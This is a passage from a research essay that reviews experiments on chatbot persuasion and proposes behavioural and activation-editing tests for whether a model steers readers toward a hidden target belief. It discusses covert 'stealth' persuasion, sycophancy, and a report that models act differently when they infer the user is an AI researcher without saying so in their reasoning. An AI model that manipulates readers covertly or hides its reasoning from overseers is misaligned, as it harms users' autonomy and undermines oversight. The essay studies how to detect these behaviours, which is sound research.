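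Costello and colleagues left out a control conversation on an unrelated topic because earlier studies had found almost no belief change after one. That is a fair reason when the outcome is average change, but not enough for a test of convergence. If doubters drift from 0.20 to 0.25 and believers from 0.80 to 0.75, the average change is zero, but the endpoint slope is 0.79 in log-odds.

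## What conversation experiments show about convergence

Several recent experiments asked people for an opinion, had them talk with a language model, and then asked again. The researchers weren't looking for fixed targets, and no experiment includes every part of the test. But some researchers published enough data to calculate an endpoint slope or compare the spread of opinion before and after the conversation, which gives a first indication of whether talking with a model makes people's opinions more similar.

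### A spoken conversation about feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these trials. In it, 616 people in the UK rated their view of feminism from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far") and were then randomly assigned to four conditions. In three, they talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One prompt told the model to support "not far enough", another told it to support "too far", and the third gave it no stance. No prompt told it to persuade anyone, and the model never saw people's ratings, though it could pick up their views from the conversation. In the control condition, people recorded their own views and got no reply.

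The researchers predicted each person's final rating from their starting rating, allowing a different slope in each condition. The table gives the slopes that their results imply. The last column is the standard deviation of final ratings among people with the same starting rating, calculated from the published figures.

| Condition | Endpoint slope | Endpoint of someone who starts at 5 | Spread before | Spread after | Spread among people with the same start |
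|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 1.02 | 4.8 | 2.50 | 2.72 | 0.9 |
| No assigned stance | 0.90 | 4.4 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 1.5 |
| "Not far enough" | 0.77 | 3.8 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 1.7 |
| "Too far" | 0.96 | 5.2 | 2.77 | 2.90 | 1.1 |

Without a conversation, people mostly repeated their first answer, so regression to the mean can't explain the lower slopes in the other conditions. The slope was lowest when the model was assigned the stance that feminism had not gone far enough. In that condition, two people who began 6 points apart would finish about 4.6 points apart. This slope and the one for the condition with no assigned stance were significantly lower than the control slope, but the slope for the "too far" condition wasn't.

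The spread of opinion in that condition did not shrink at all, even though a slope of 0.77 looks like partial compensation. People who started from the same rating ended up nearly twice as far apart as they did without a conversation, and this offset the convergence between people who started from different ratings. Some people probably moved a long way while others hardly moved. They did not gather around a common opinion, but the model could still have had a target, because stubborn people would respond less to well-aimed text.

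If the model were steering people toward a fixed target, the intercept and slope would put that target at −0.1 on the 0-to-10 scale, practically at the "not far enough" end. The estimate is imprecise. A slope of 0.67, near the bottom of its confidence interval, would put the target at about 1.5, and a slope of 0.88 would put it far off the scale. A model that pushed everyone as far as possible toward "not far enough" could also produce this line. Telling the two apart would require people who start beyond the target, which is impossible if the target is at the end of the scale.

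### What the end of the scale explains

The limit of the scale can also lower the slope. Someone who starts at 0 can't move further toward "not far enough", while someone who starts at 9 has plenty of room. A push in that direction therefore narrows the gap between them even if both hear an equally strong case.

If a tenth of the people in the "not far enough" condition started at 0 and stayed there, and everyone else moved down by exactly one point, the slope would be 0.94, given the average and spread of their starting ratings. This floor effect would account for about a quarter of the drop from 1 to 0.77. Its true share of the drop depends on how many people started near 0. About 15% of all participants started at either end of the scale.

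Frantzi and colleagues tested whether the ends of the scale caused the lower slopes. They repeated the analysis without people who had started below 2 or above 8 and got similar results. In a regression designed for scales with fixed ends, the slope in the "not far enough" condition was still significantly lower than in the control condition, but the difference for the model with no assigned stance shrank and was no longer significant. So the slope of 0.77 probably reflects more than a floor effect, while the slope of 0.90 is weak evidence of any convergence.

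The trial's biggest gap is that it lacked the right comparison, a group of people who all heard the same fixed message. The slope of 1.02 shows only what happens when people hear nothing. Someone who disagrees with a message is more likely to find its arguments new, and may also feel it is polite to concede something. If everyone had listened to the same ten-minute talk on why feminism has not gone far enough, the slope might also have been about 0.77.

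### What the model told supporters and opponents

Frantzi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro code whether GPT-4o engaged with the reasons that people first gave for their views. Gemini's codes matched a researcher's in 18 of 19 test conversations. This measured a feature of GPT-4o's text, but not how much the text pushed people toward a particular belief.

When GPT-4o supported "not far enough", it engaged with the reasons of 95.0% of the people who agreed with it and 82.7% of those who disagreed. When it supported "too far", the figures were 91.7% and 24.5%. It also hedged in 89% of conversations in the "too far" condition, compared with 56 to 66% in the others, and evaded an argument by changing the subject in 55%, compared with 21 to 27%.

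GPT-4o's text therefore varied with the reader, as the test requires, but not in the way compensation would predict. A model steering people toward "too far" should make its strongest case to those who think feminism has not gone far enough, but GPT-4o mostly avoided those readers' arguments. Frantzi and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which involves a target for the reader's belief. The assigned stance may have conflicted with a tendency the model already had, since it moved people toward "not far enough" even without an assigned stance. Coherent, widely accepted arguments for "too far" may also be scarcer.

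However, how much a reply engages with someone's reasons doesn't show how hard it pushes them toward a stance, because changing the subject can be an effective tactic and an engaged reply may end up agreeing with them. Tone is also a poor guide. Sycophancy, here meaning a pattern of praise and softened disagreement, was coded in 87 to 98% of conversations. People found sycophantic conversations more persuasive, but sycophancy had no detectable relationship with how far their opinions moved. A coder who looked only at tone would have concluded that GPT-4o was accommodating nearly everyone, when it was moving people toward its assigned stance.

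The assigned stances did affect people. Those who started at the midpoint finished about 1.3 points apart depending on the model's stance. But these stances had a direction and no stopping point, like the instructions Costello and colleagues gave to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, so they don't show whether the test could detect a planted target.

### Ordinary conversations and the spread of opinion

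*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) extends the evidence beyond GPT-4o and feminism, covering 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Its 4,088 American participants rated proposals from 0 to 10, talked with a model for about ten minutes, and rated them again. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel instead of the proposals.

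The only instruction to the models that discussed policy was not to reveal their name or maker, so the trial is well suited to studying what models are inclined to do without a goal in the prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with those of earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, in which random samples of citizens read balanced briefing materials, discussed the proposals in small groups and questioned experts. On average, the models shifted people's views in similar directions to the polls, while conversations about travel did not.

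The polls had reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13, but after conversations with models it rose by 0.11 for questions about US politics and 0.10 for questions about how chatbots should behave. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 in the polls, but it grew by 0.03 with the models, which was not statistically significant.

The standard deviation rose significantly from people's earlier answers, but the rise did not differ significantly from that in the travel group (p = 0.07). Part of the rise may therefore come from answering the same question twice. In the feminism trial, the spread rose by 0.22 among people who had only recorded their own views.

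Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the models didn't move people's beliefs closer together, though they didn't test this. Accommodation would widen the spread, because it produces a slope above 1. But the spread can also widen when the slope is below 1. When GPT-4o had no assigned stance, the slope was 0.90 and the spread rose by 0.14.

A rough calculation suggests that something similar happened here. On the political questions, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points, up or down. If the changes followed a bell curve and the starting spread was about 2.7, as in the feminism trial, a rise of 0.11 in the spread implies a slope of about 0.95. On the chatbot questions, where ratings changed by an average of 1.30 points, the slope would be about 0.86. Ordinary inconsistency in people's answers could produce slopes like these, so they are not evidence of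 compensation. But they show that a wider spread isn't good evidence of accommodation either.

The results are more useful for ruling out strong convergence. If the models had brought everyone to roughly the same opinion on a proposal, the spread of opinions would have nearly disappeared. Participants started all over an 11-point scale and moved about one point each, which is too little for them to end up in the same place.

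Hewitt and colleagues reported the spread for all six models together, so if each model had a different target, its own readers might have converged even though the combined group did not. The models' average effects on opinion were very similar, which makes large differences between their targets unlikely. The researchers have published their data, so someone could probably calculate a separate slope for each model.

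A smaller spread wouldn't have proved steering, though, because people in the polls moved closer together by getting the same balanced information and listening to one another.

### A model that gave ground

A model that steers readers toward a target belief should keep pushing if their views don't change. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite.

In one experiment, 266 people in the US were each given one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated their topic with GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose each person's stated view. For one of these groups, the prompt also included personal details and the person's answers to earlier questions. A control group read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web.

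After each debate, the researchers had the model rate its agreement with the claim, based on the conversation so far. On a five-point scale, the standard model's rating moved by an average of 1.2 points, usually toward neutral, while people's ratings changed only 0.12 points more than in the control group. When the model was given personal information, its rating moved by about 1.5 points, and people's ratings changed 0.18 points more than in the control group. Neither difference from the control group was significant. The gap between the person and the standard model fell from 3.5 to 1.7 points. In more than 60% of the conversations where the gap narrowed, the model moved more than the person did.

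The readers' views barely changed, but the model still backed down from the position in its prompt. It backed down further when it knew more about the readers, as accommodation predicts. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o did not hold on to its prompted position, but weaker evidence about targets a model might acquire in training, because a model could abandon a role and still have a preference about what people believe. A persuader may also concede points to keep someone listening, and the researchers measured the model's stated position, not how strongly its messages pushed readers toward a belief.

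Jiang and colleagues' results can't provide an endpoint slope, because they report how much people's ratings changed but not in which direction. An average change of 0.87 points, the figure for people who debated the standard model, could mean that everyone moved toward the model or that half of them moved away. This is a pity, because the control group's fixed statements are the closest thing in these trials to giving everyone the same text. (They weren't identical, since people on opposite sides read opposite statements. The paper also gives a final sample of 259, although its three groups add up to 249.)

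If the model opposes everyone in a trial and persuades them, supporters become less supportive and opponents less opposed, so the slope also falls below 1 even though the model has no target belief. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that this can happen. Of the people who talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant, but the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots was not.

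Readers with mild opinions would help distinguish a contrarian model from one that steers readers toward a fixed belief, but only four of the 83 participants began with a neutral view. The researchers judged changes of opinion from the conversation logs, so they may have counted some polite concessions as changes of mind.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all of these trials, people knew they were there to discuss a particular topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

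Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

This chatbot was contrarian and had no fixed target, but the result shows how hard it would be to detect one from people's opinions in everyday use. Suppose a model has a target and a typical reader starts one standard deviation away from it. The endpoint slope is about 0.97 if the reader moves 0.034 standard deviations closer, and 0.64 if the reader moves 0.36 closer.

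The hidden version changes the slope much less, so detecting that change would take about 110 times as many readers. If people's answers vary as much as in Shen and colleagues' study of hidden incentives, an experiment needs about 100 people per group to detect the effect of open conversations and about 11,000 to detect the effect of hidden persuasion. If answers were as stable as in Frantzi and colleagues' control group, about 1,900 per group would be enough to detect hidden persuasion, but people are unlikely to be as consistent over eight weeks as over ten minutes.

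Kalla's experiment, though large, was too small for this purpose. If its three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. If answers varied as much as in Shen and colleagues' study, the smallest difference in slope that groups of this size could detect is about 0.11, three times the expected effect.

A slope near 1 in everyday use is therefore weak evidence about which belief, if any, a model steers readers toward. The model might adjust its text perfectly to each reader, but readers might skim it, ignore it or rarely raise the topic. Their responsiveness $k$ would then be so small that the product $kg$ in the endpoint equation stays close to 0 whatever the gain $g$ is. An experimenter can get around this by having a panel attentively read the replies that people receive in everyday use. The panel's responsiveness should be much higher, which would make it easier to see any relationship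 between a text's push and its intended reader's starting belief.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) made a similar point shortly before Kalla's results appeared. In a UK AI Security Institute study with almost 20,000 conversations, models moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli found no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. However, people may come to use chatbots differently, and a model that steers toward a fixed belief would then have more opportunity to influence them. A model's text is therefore worth testing even if it has little effect on opinion today.

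### Convergence so far

The clearest convergence may come from conversations that correct a false belief. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. A model fact-checked the claim each person described. Confidence in the claims fell more than after a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and people who believed most strongly in election fraud changed the most.

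That pattern gives a slope below 1, but honest teaching would produce it too. All participants started on the same side of the evidence, and those furthest from it had the most to learn. They also had the most room to move down, and random error in their first answers would exaggerate the change. Changing the evidence would help distinguish teaching from steering, but an experimenter can't do that for a past election.

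The trials show no sign that models bring people to a common belief on contested questions. The lowest slope was 0.77, in a condition where the researchers had given the model a stance, and even then people's final opinions were as spread out as their starting ones. Without an assigned stance, the slope was closer to 1 and the spread rose slightly. These results make a large effect on users unlikely for the models and topics tested. They are much weaker evidence about the models' aims, because a model could have a target and be bad at reaching it. In MindGames, for example, o3 mostly failed when it had to find out for itself what its partner knew and wanted, although this matters less when people spend ten minutes explaining their opinions.

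None of the trials includes a swap test, so even the slope of 0.77 has two possible explanations. People who disagreed with the model may have been easier to move with any text, or the model may have given them a stronger case. To help settle this, a new panel could read the model's side of Frantzi and colleagues' conversations from the "not far enough" condition, with each transcript going both to people who think feminism has gone too far and to people who think it hasn't gone far enough. If the slope among people who read the same transcript is also about 0.77, the convergence came from differences in how easily the readers were moved. If the slope is close to 1, and the transcripts from conversations with opponents move everyone further, the model was making a stronger case to opponents.

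The same could be done for the "too far" condition, to test whether avoiding people's arguments made the model less persuasive. Frantzi and colleagues are releasing the model's side of 19 conversations, which is enough for a pilot. With 80 readers per transcript, the standard error of each transcript's effect would be about 0.2 points on the 0-to-10 scale, if opinions vary as much as they did in the original "not far enough" condition. The transcripts would probably move readers less than the original conversations moved participants, though, because readers would see only half of a conversation with someone else.

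## Whether compensation would show an aim inside the model

Suppose a model has passed every test so far. Its text brings readers from both sides to 0.7, new evidence doesn't move that endpoint, and the swap test shows that the text is responsible. The remaining innocent explanation is that the model is imitating a skilled persuader who would compensate in the same way.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes the view behind this explanation, which is that a model with only pre-training is a simulator. On this view, the model can continue the text of any character in its training data without being any of them, and post-training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant. A target belief could then belong to a character rather than to the model.

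An aim, in the sense used here, is a target that the model carries from one situation to another and pursues by producing text for its expected effect on the reader. A target that comes with a character the model is imitating should disappear when the character changes. The difference doesn't matter to readers, because an imitated persuader moves them just as far as a real one, but it matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

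### Changing the character and the task

An experimenter can look for an aim by repeating the compensation test while the model writes as different people, such as a chief executive who wants staff back in the office and a union official who wants them to keep working from home. They can also vary the genre (a letter, an encyclopedia entry, a dialogue) and the task. Each version gives a separate estimate of the target.

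If the model is imitating, the target might be 0.9 in the chief executive's letters and 0.3 in the union official's, and the encyclopedia entry might have none. If the model has an aim of its own, the estimates should stay near 0.7. The union official's letter to the doubter, who starts at 0.2, is the most useful case. The official would be happy to leave this reader doubtful that working from home lowers output, but a model aiming for 0.7 would have to argue for the claim. The official's letter to the believer is less useful because both the official and a model aiming for 0.7 would raise doubts.

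Imitation could still produce a stable target if most people who write about a subject hold similar views. A target that disappears in other roles could also matter, because it might belong to the assistant character that ordinary users talk to. G. and Lindsey found some evidence that this character is special. They measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its predictions about the next token. A post-trained Llama model had the lowest entropy when it read text it had written as the default assistant. Entropy was slightly higher when the model wrote and read as another character, and higher again when it wrote as one character and read as a different one. It therefore makes sense to vary the genre and task first, while keeping the assistant character.

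### Before and after training on rewards

If a model with only pre-training compensates toward 0.7, imitation is enough to explain the result. Such a model doesn't reliably answer questions, so the experimenter would give it the start of a document, such as an advice column that prints the doubter's letter, and let it write the reply.

The experimenter can then repeat the test on versions of the same model saved at later stages of training. G. and Lindsey compared four versions of OLMo-3 32B in this way to study whether models recognise their own writing. The pre-trained version was about equally confident when predicting its own text and other models' text. After training on example replies, the model was more confident on its own text, but only when that text appeared as the assistant's turn. Training on people's or models' preferences between replies extended the effect to other formats,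 and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. The same versions would suit a compensation test.

A target that first appears after training on ratings or rewards would be evidence against simple imitation of the pre-training data. But that training may only have selected a more persuasive character, and it needn't have taught the model about the consequences of its words. In OLMo-3, self-recognition appeared after two training stages that did not use text the model was producing at the time.

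A copy of the model trained with random rewards would be a useful control. If the copy acquires the same target, the content of the rewards didn't cause it. G. and Lindsey cite work in which some common reinforcement learning methods made models' output less varied even with random rewards.

### Editing the model's picture of the reader

The tests so far change the prompt. An internal version of the test keeps the prompt the same and changes what the model represents about the reader. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. The test then has three steps:

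1. Train a probe to read the reader's belief from the model's activations.
2. Alter the activations so that they represent a different belief.
3. Let the model write its reply, and measure the push of the text with a panel of readers.

If the target is 0.7 and the prompt comes from the doubter, full compensation without any edit requires a push of +2.23 in log-odds. If the experimenter changes the represented belief from 0.2 to 0.8, the push should become −0.54. The model would then raise doubts for someone who had just expressed doubt, and a real doubter who read the text would finish at 0.13. The edit would not change a constant push, while under accommodation the model would support the claim more.

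This result would show that the model uses its estimate of the reader's belief and isn't just reacting to a phrase such as "I doubt that". It would not rule out imitation, because a model that imitates a persuader must also track the persuader's audience.

To test for an aim more directly, an experimenter would have to find the target $T$ inside the model and edit it. The push is $g(T-\hat b)$, where $\hat b$ is the model's estimate of the reader's belief, so changing $\hat b$ should affect the text for that reader only. Changing $T$ from 0.7 to 0.3 should lower the push by the same amount for every reader, which is 1.69 in log-odds if $g$ is 1. If the aim is the model's own, editing $T$ should have the same effect when the model writes as someone else. No published study appears to have found a representation of such a target.

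### What researchers can read and rewrite

Representations of the reader are better established. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found that several chatbots represent a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status as directions in their activations. Viegas (2024) noted that if someone writes that they own a Rolls-Royce and a probe classifies them as wealthy, the probe may be detecting a fact about the user or only about the words. A probe for belief would need similar checks. It should give different results for "I doubt it, but my brother is convinced" and "I'm convinced, but my brother doubts it".

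The closest work to the internal test is *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used two copies of the same model, with the weights of both unchanged. The first copy read a conversation, while the second saw only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their income level. The researchers added a small connection that compressed the first copy's activations into 128 numbers and wrote them into the second copy. They trained it until the second copy's answers matched those the model gave after reading the whole conversation. They could then change how the model represented the user by editing what the connection wrote.

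In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for editing the original activations directly and 13% for random edits of the same size. They also changed open-ended text, such as which film the model recommended, and more generally could change a model's response to an identical request. So the main step of the internal test is feasible, at least in small models.

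This method would be difficult to apply to belief. Holmov and colleagues studied 13 attributes, none of which was belief in a particular claim. Their edits also changed the answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average. If an edit to the doubter's belief also made the model represent the doubter as less educated or more left-wing, either change could affect the text. The experimenter would therefore need comparison edits to unrelated attributes.

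The third difficulty is that a probe trained on sentences like "I give this claim a probability of 0.2" might miss doubts that people express indirectly. Probes trained on users who stated an attribute outright scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on attributes that the models had inferred from natural conversations.

An edit can also fail to do what the experimenter intended. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that editing activations shifts general dispositions, such as sycophancy, more easily than it adds specific knowledge, such as the biography of Marie Curie. A reader's doubt about a particular claim may be closer to specific knowledge. A simple check is to ask the edited model to guess the reader's belief. If the guess moves only from 0.2 to 0.5, full compensation predicts a push of +0.85, not −0.54.

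Edits can have side effects too. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives examples of edits that changed how deeply a model reasoned, whether it supported its claims with evidence and how much it personalised its replies. Any of these changes could affect a text's push, so the test also needs random edits of the same strength for comparison.

Reading the model's written reasoning would be easier, but it probably isn't a good substitute for these tests. *User awareness in frontier models* reports that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher, and that they rarely acknowledge this in their reasoning.

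### Predicting the reader's reaction

A model could compensate by following a rule such as "give doubters a strong case". This requires estimating what the reader believes, but not predicting how the text will affect them. If the model represented the reader's likely reaction before writing and chose its text accordingly, that would be better evidence that it wrote the text for its effect on the reader.

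An experimenter could test this by editing how persuadable the model takes the doubter to be. If the model expects the doubter to respond half as much to any given text, it should push twice as hard, at about 4.5 instead of 2.23. A rule based only on the starting belief predicts no change. (A model that imitated a persuader closely enough might imitate the persuader's forecasts too, so this test would need repeating across characters.)

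There is good evidence that some features of a model's text are determined before it writes them. G. and Lindsey gave models open-ended prompts, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Across 50 attempts at each prompt, the post-trained model concentrated on far fewer topics than the pre-trained one. They also replaced the prompt's stored activations with those from a prompt about haggis. The model then wrongly reported that someone else had written the beginning of its answer, apparently because the answer no longer matched its stored intention. The replacement had the same effect in all eight subjects they tried, although its timing mattered. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) similarly used activations from before the first word of the answer to predict later behaviour, such as whether the model would decline to answer.

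These plans concern what the model will write, and there is less evidence about what it expects from the reader. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) examined a model that listens to speech. When a user asked what makes tap water "safe to drink", the model's middle layers predicted some of the words before the user said them. But predicting the rest of someone's sentence is easier than predicting how they will react to an argument they haven't heard yet.

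Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested reactions more directly. After a model answered a question, they had it write the user's next message and checked whether that message responded to the answer. When the 11 models always chose the most likely next token, most almost never responded to the answer, and many repeated the original question. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B responded to the answer 22% of the time on school maths problems.

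Training can change this. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small model on examples of good multi-turn collaboration, and its rate on two benchmarks rose from 1 or 2% to between 46 and 48%. The training covered only the assistant's side of the conversation. A version trained with reinforcement learning improved less, to about 10%, but kept its accuracy in maths, while the first version's fell from 63% to 40%. So rewards for how a conversation goes may teach a model to anticipate the other person. The low rates before training are weak evidence that models can't do this, since developers rarely train them to write as the user. The test also comes after the model has answered, so it doesn't show whether the model used a prediction to choose its answer.

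Developers can also build such a prediction deliberately. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes a system in which a model receives a therapist's message and predicts how ready the patient will be to change afterwards. An experimenter would be looking for a similar prediction inside an ordinary chatbot, where nobody had built one in.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) show in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* that probes can follow persuasion as it happens. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it read invented dialogues, using about 100 examples of each outcome, then tested them on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The probes were most accurate around the middle of these conversations, when people usually said whether they would donate. In dialogues between language models, the signal came in the last turn or two.

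However, the probe could confuse politeness with persuasion. In one conversation where the person refused to donate, its estimate rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day. More importantly, Llama only read these dialogues. To get evidence about a model's aims, the experimenter would have to apply the probe to the model doing the persuading and show that changing the activations it reads changes that model's next message.

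### Behaviour and beliefs in a grid world

The study that best combines behavioural tests with probes is about navigation rather than persuasion. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids one step at a time to reach a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the model made 10 attempts at each of 10 grids.

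The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Changing the grid in these ways resembles changing the genre to test whether a target persists. But the model also moved toward objects that only looked like goals. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key.

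The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The reconstructed picture was blurry but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions.

The reconstructed map allowed Arghal and colleagues to judge moves by what the model seemed to believe. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map, so many apparent failures may have been sensible moves based on a mistaken map. A model that steers readers could fail in the same way, by misjudging a reader and writing text that suits its mistaken picture of them.

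These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. About 87% of the moves were right on the real grid, so the reconstructed map explained the model's behaviour less well than the real grid did. The 57.9% would also need to be compared with how often a random wrong move fits the map, since several moves can be equally good.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by editing its activations. Editing a single layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers edited every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. The probes had therefore found information that was present in the model, but it was unclear whether the model acted on that information. An experimenter might also read the doubter's belief from one layer and find that changing it there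 does not affect the text.

After the model reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from about 75% to 60%, while a probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. In a persuasion test, the reader's belief may therefore be easiest to find before the model starts reasoning.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a purely behavioural measure. It asks how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, compared with assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among $n$ options, the measure is

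$$\max_\beta \; E\big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\big],$$

where $d$ is the choice, $s$ is the situation and $\pi_\beta$ is a chooser that prefers options in proportion to $e^{\beta U}$. $U$ is how well an option serves the goal, and $\beta$ is how reliably the chooser follows it. For a given level of success, this chooser is as random as possible, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum.

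In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting chooser gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

The same calculation works for a model that writes to the doubter and the believer equally often and can push either one up or down. If it pushes them toward 0.7 in 80% of its replies, it scores 0.19 for that goal. A model that always pushes up moves the doubter toward 0.7 but the believer away from it, so it scores 0. A model that always accommodates scores 0.69, as much as one that always compensates, because under this measure reliably avoiding a goal is as goal-directed as reliably pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues note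 that giving negative scores to systems that do worse than chance would fix this.

They also prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. If a system can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate step, they show that it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. This second result complicates tests for belief, because a model whose goal was to get companies to lease more offices, and which could do so only by changing readers' beliefs, would seem to be aiming at the beliefs. This is a version of Scheffler's problem of multiple goals.

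The score depends heavily on which outcome the experimenter chooses. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly those choices, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. The experimenter has to score it on the reader's endpoint. The score can also change when the situations change, even if the system barely does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help separate true goals from ones that merely fit the original situations. Testing a model in new roles and tasks has the same purpose.

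### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A measurement, in their view, shows only how well a chosen description fits a system. They have several reasons:

- **Goals have no natural level of detail.** A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or cheese right now, and its behaviour may fit all of these.
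- **Different mechanisms can produce the same goal.** A probe that recognises one of them may miss the others.
- **Part of a goal may lie outside the system.** A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all.
- **Agents respond to one another.** If two mice compete, each has to consider what the other expects it to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

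They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance.

The experiment is the least convincing part of the argument because it tried to read a task from the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. Most of the probes described above read activations, which show what a model is doing with a particular input, so the failure is weak evidence about whether they would reveal the task. Arghal and colleagues' results partly answer the argument, since their probes recovered some of the model's upcoming moves. But those were plans for a goal stated in the prompt, so the study doesn't show that a probe could discover an unknown goal.

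The point about different mechanisms is a serious objection to a universal goal detector, but a weaker one to a probe trained on the single model being studied. Models may also have more in common than the argument suggests. When Holmov and colleagues translated representations of users from one model to another, the second model then agreed with the first in 53 or 54% of the cases where they had disagreed about the user, compared with 30% for a random translation. But this result concerns beliefs about users, and goals may be less alike across models.

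The problem of detail can't be solved completely, but an experimenter can ask more narrowly whether a model's text keeps readers' belief in a stated claim near 0.7 despite disturbances listed beforehand. Whether the model "wants" readers to believe something may depend on how the model is described, but the result of this test doesn't depend on the description in the same way. Using single replies to scripted readers also avoids most of the difficulty with agents that respond to each other.

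Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They propose observing how systems behave in realistic simulations, including whether the behaviour persists and how it responds to interventions, without assuming that the systems have intentions. A compensation test with simulated readers would be quite close to this. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that a realistic simulation may not stay realistic, because people's use of these systems keeps changing.

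### How far to update on a result

Even if the idea of an aim is somewhat vague, an experimenter can say how much a result should change their confidence in it. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a model has an aim concerning the claim about working from home. They expect a model with such an aim to pass the compensation test 60% of the time, and a model without one to pass 5% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. After a pass, the probability of an aim is

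$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.39.$$

A pass raises the probability that the model has such an aim from 5% to 39%, so it probably still has none. A failure lowers the probability to about 2%. This drop is small partly because the starting probability was low, and partly because a model with such an aim would often fail anyway, for instance by not detecting what its readers believe.

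The result depends most on the 5% pass rate for models without an aim, which could be too low mainly because such models may imitate skilled persuaders. If 20% of them would pass for this reason, a pass raises the probability that the model has an aim only to 14%.

Testing the model in other roles and tasks can then help. Suppose, with the original figures, that among models that have passed, the target persists in half of those with an aim and a tenth of those without one. The probability of an aim then rises from 39% to 76% if the target persists and falls to 26% if it doesn't. The experimenter has to estimate these rates among models that have passed the first test, because a mistake in measuring readers' beliefs could affect both results.
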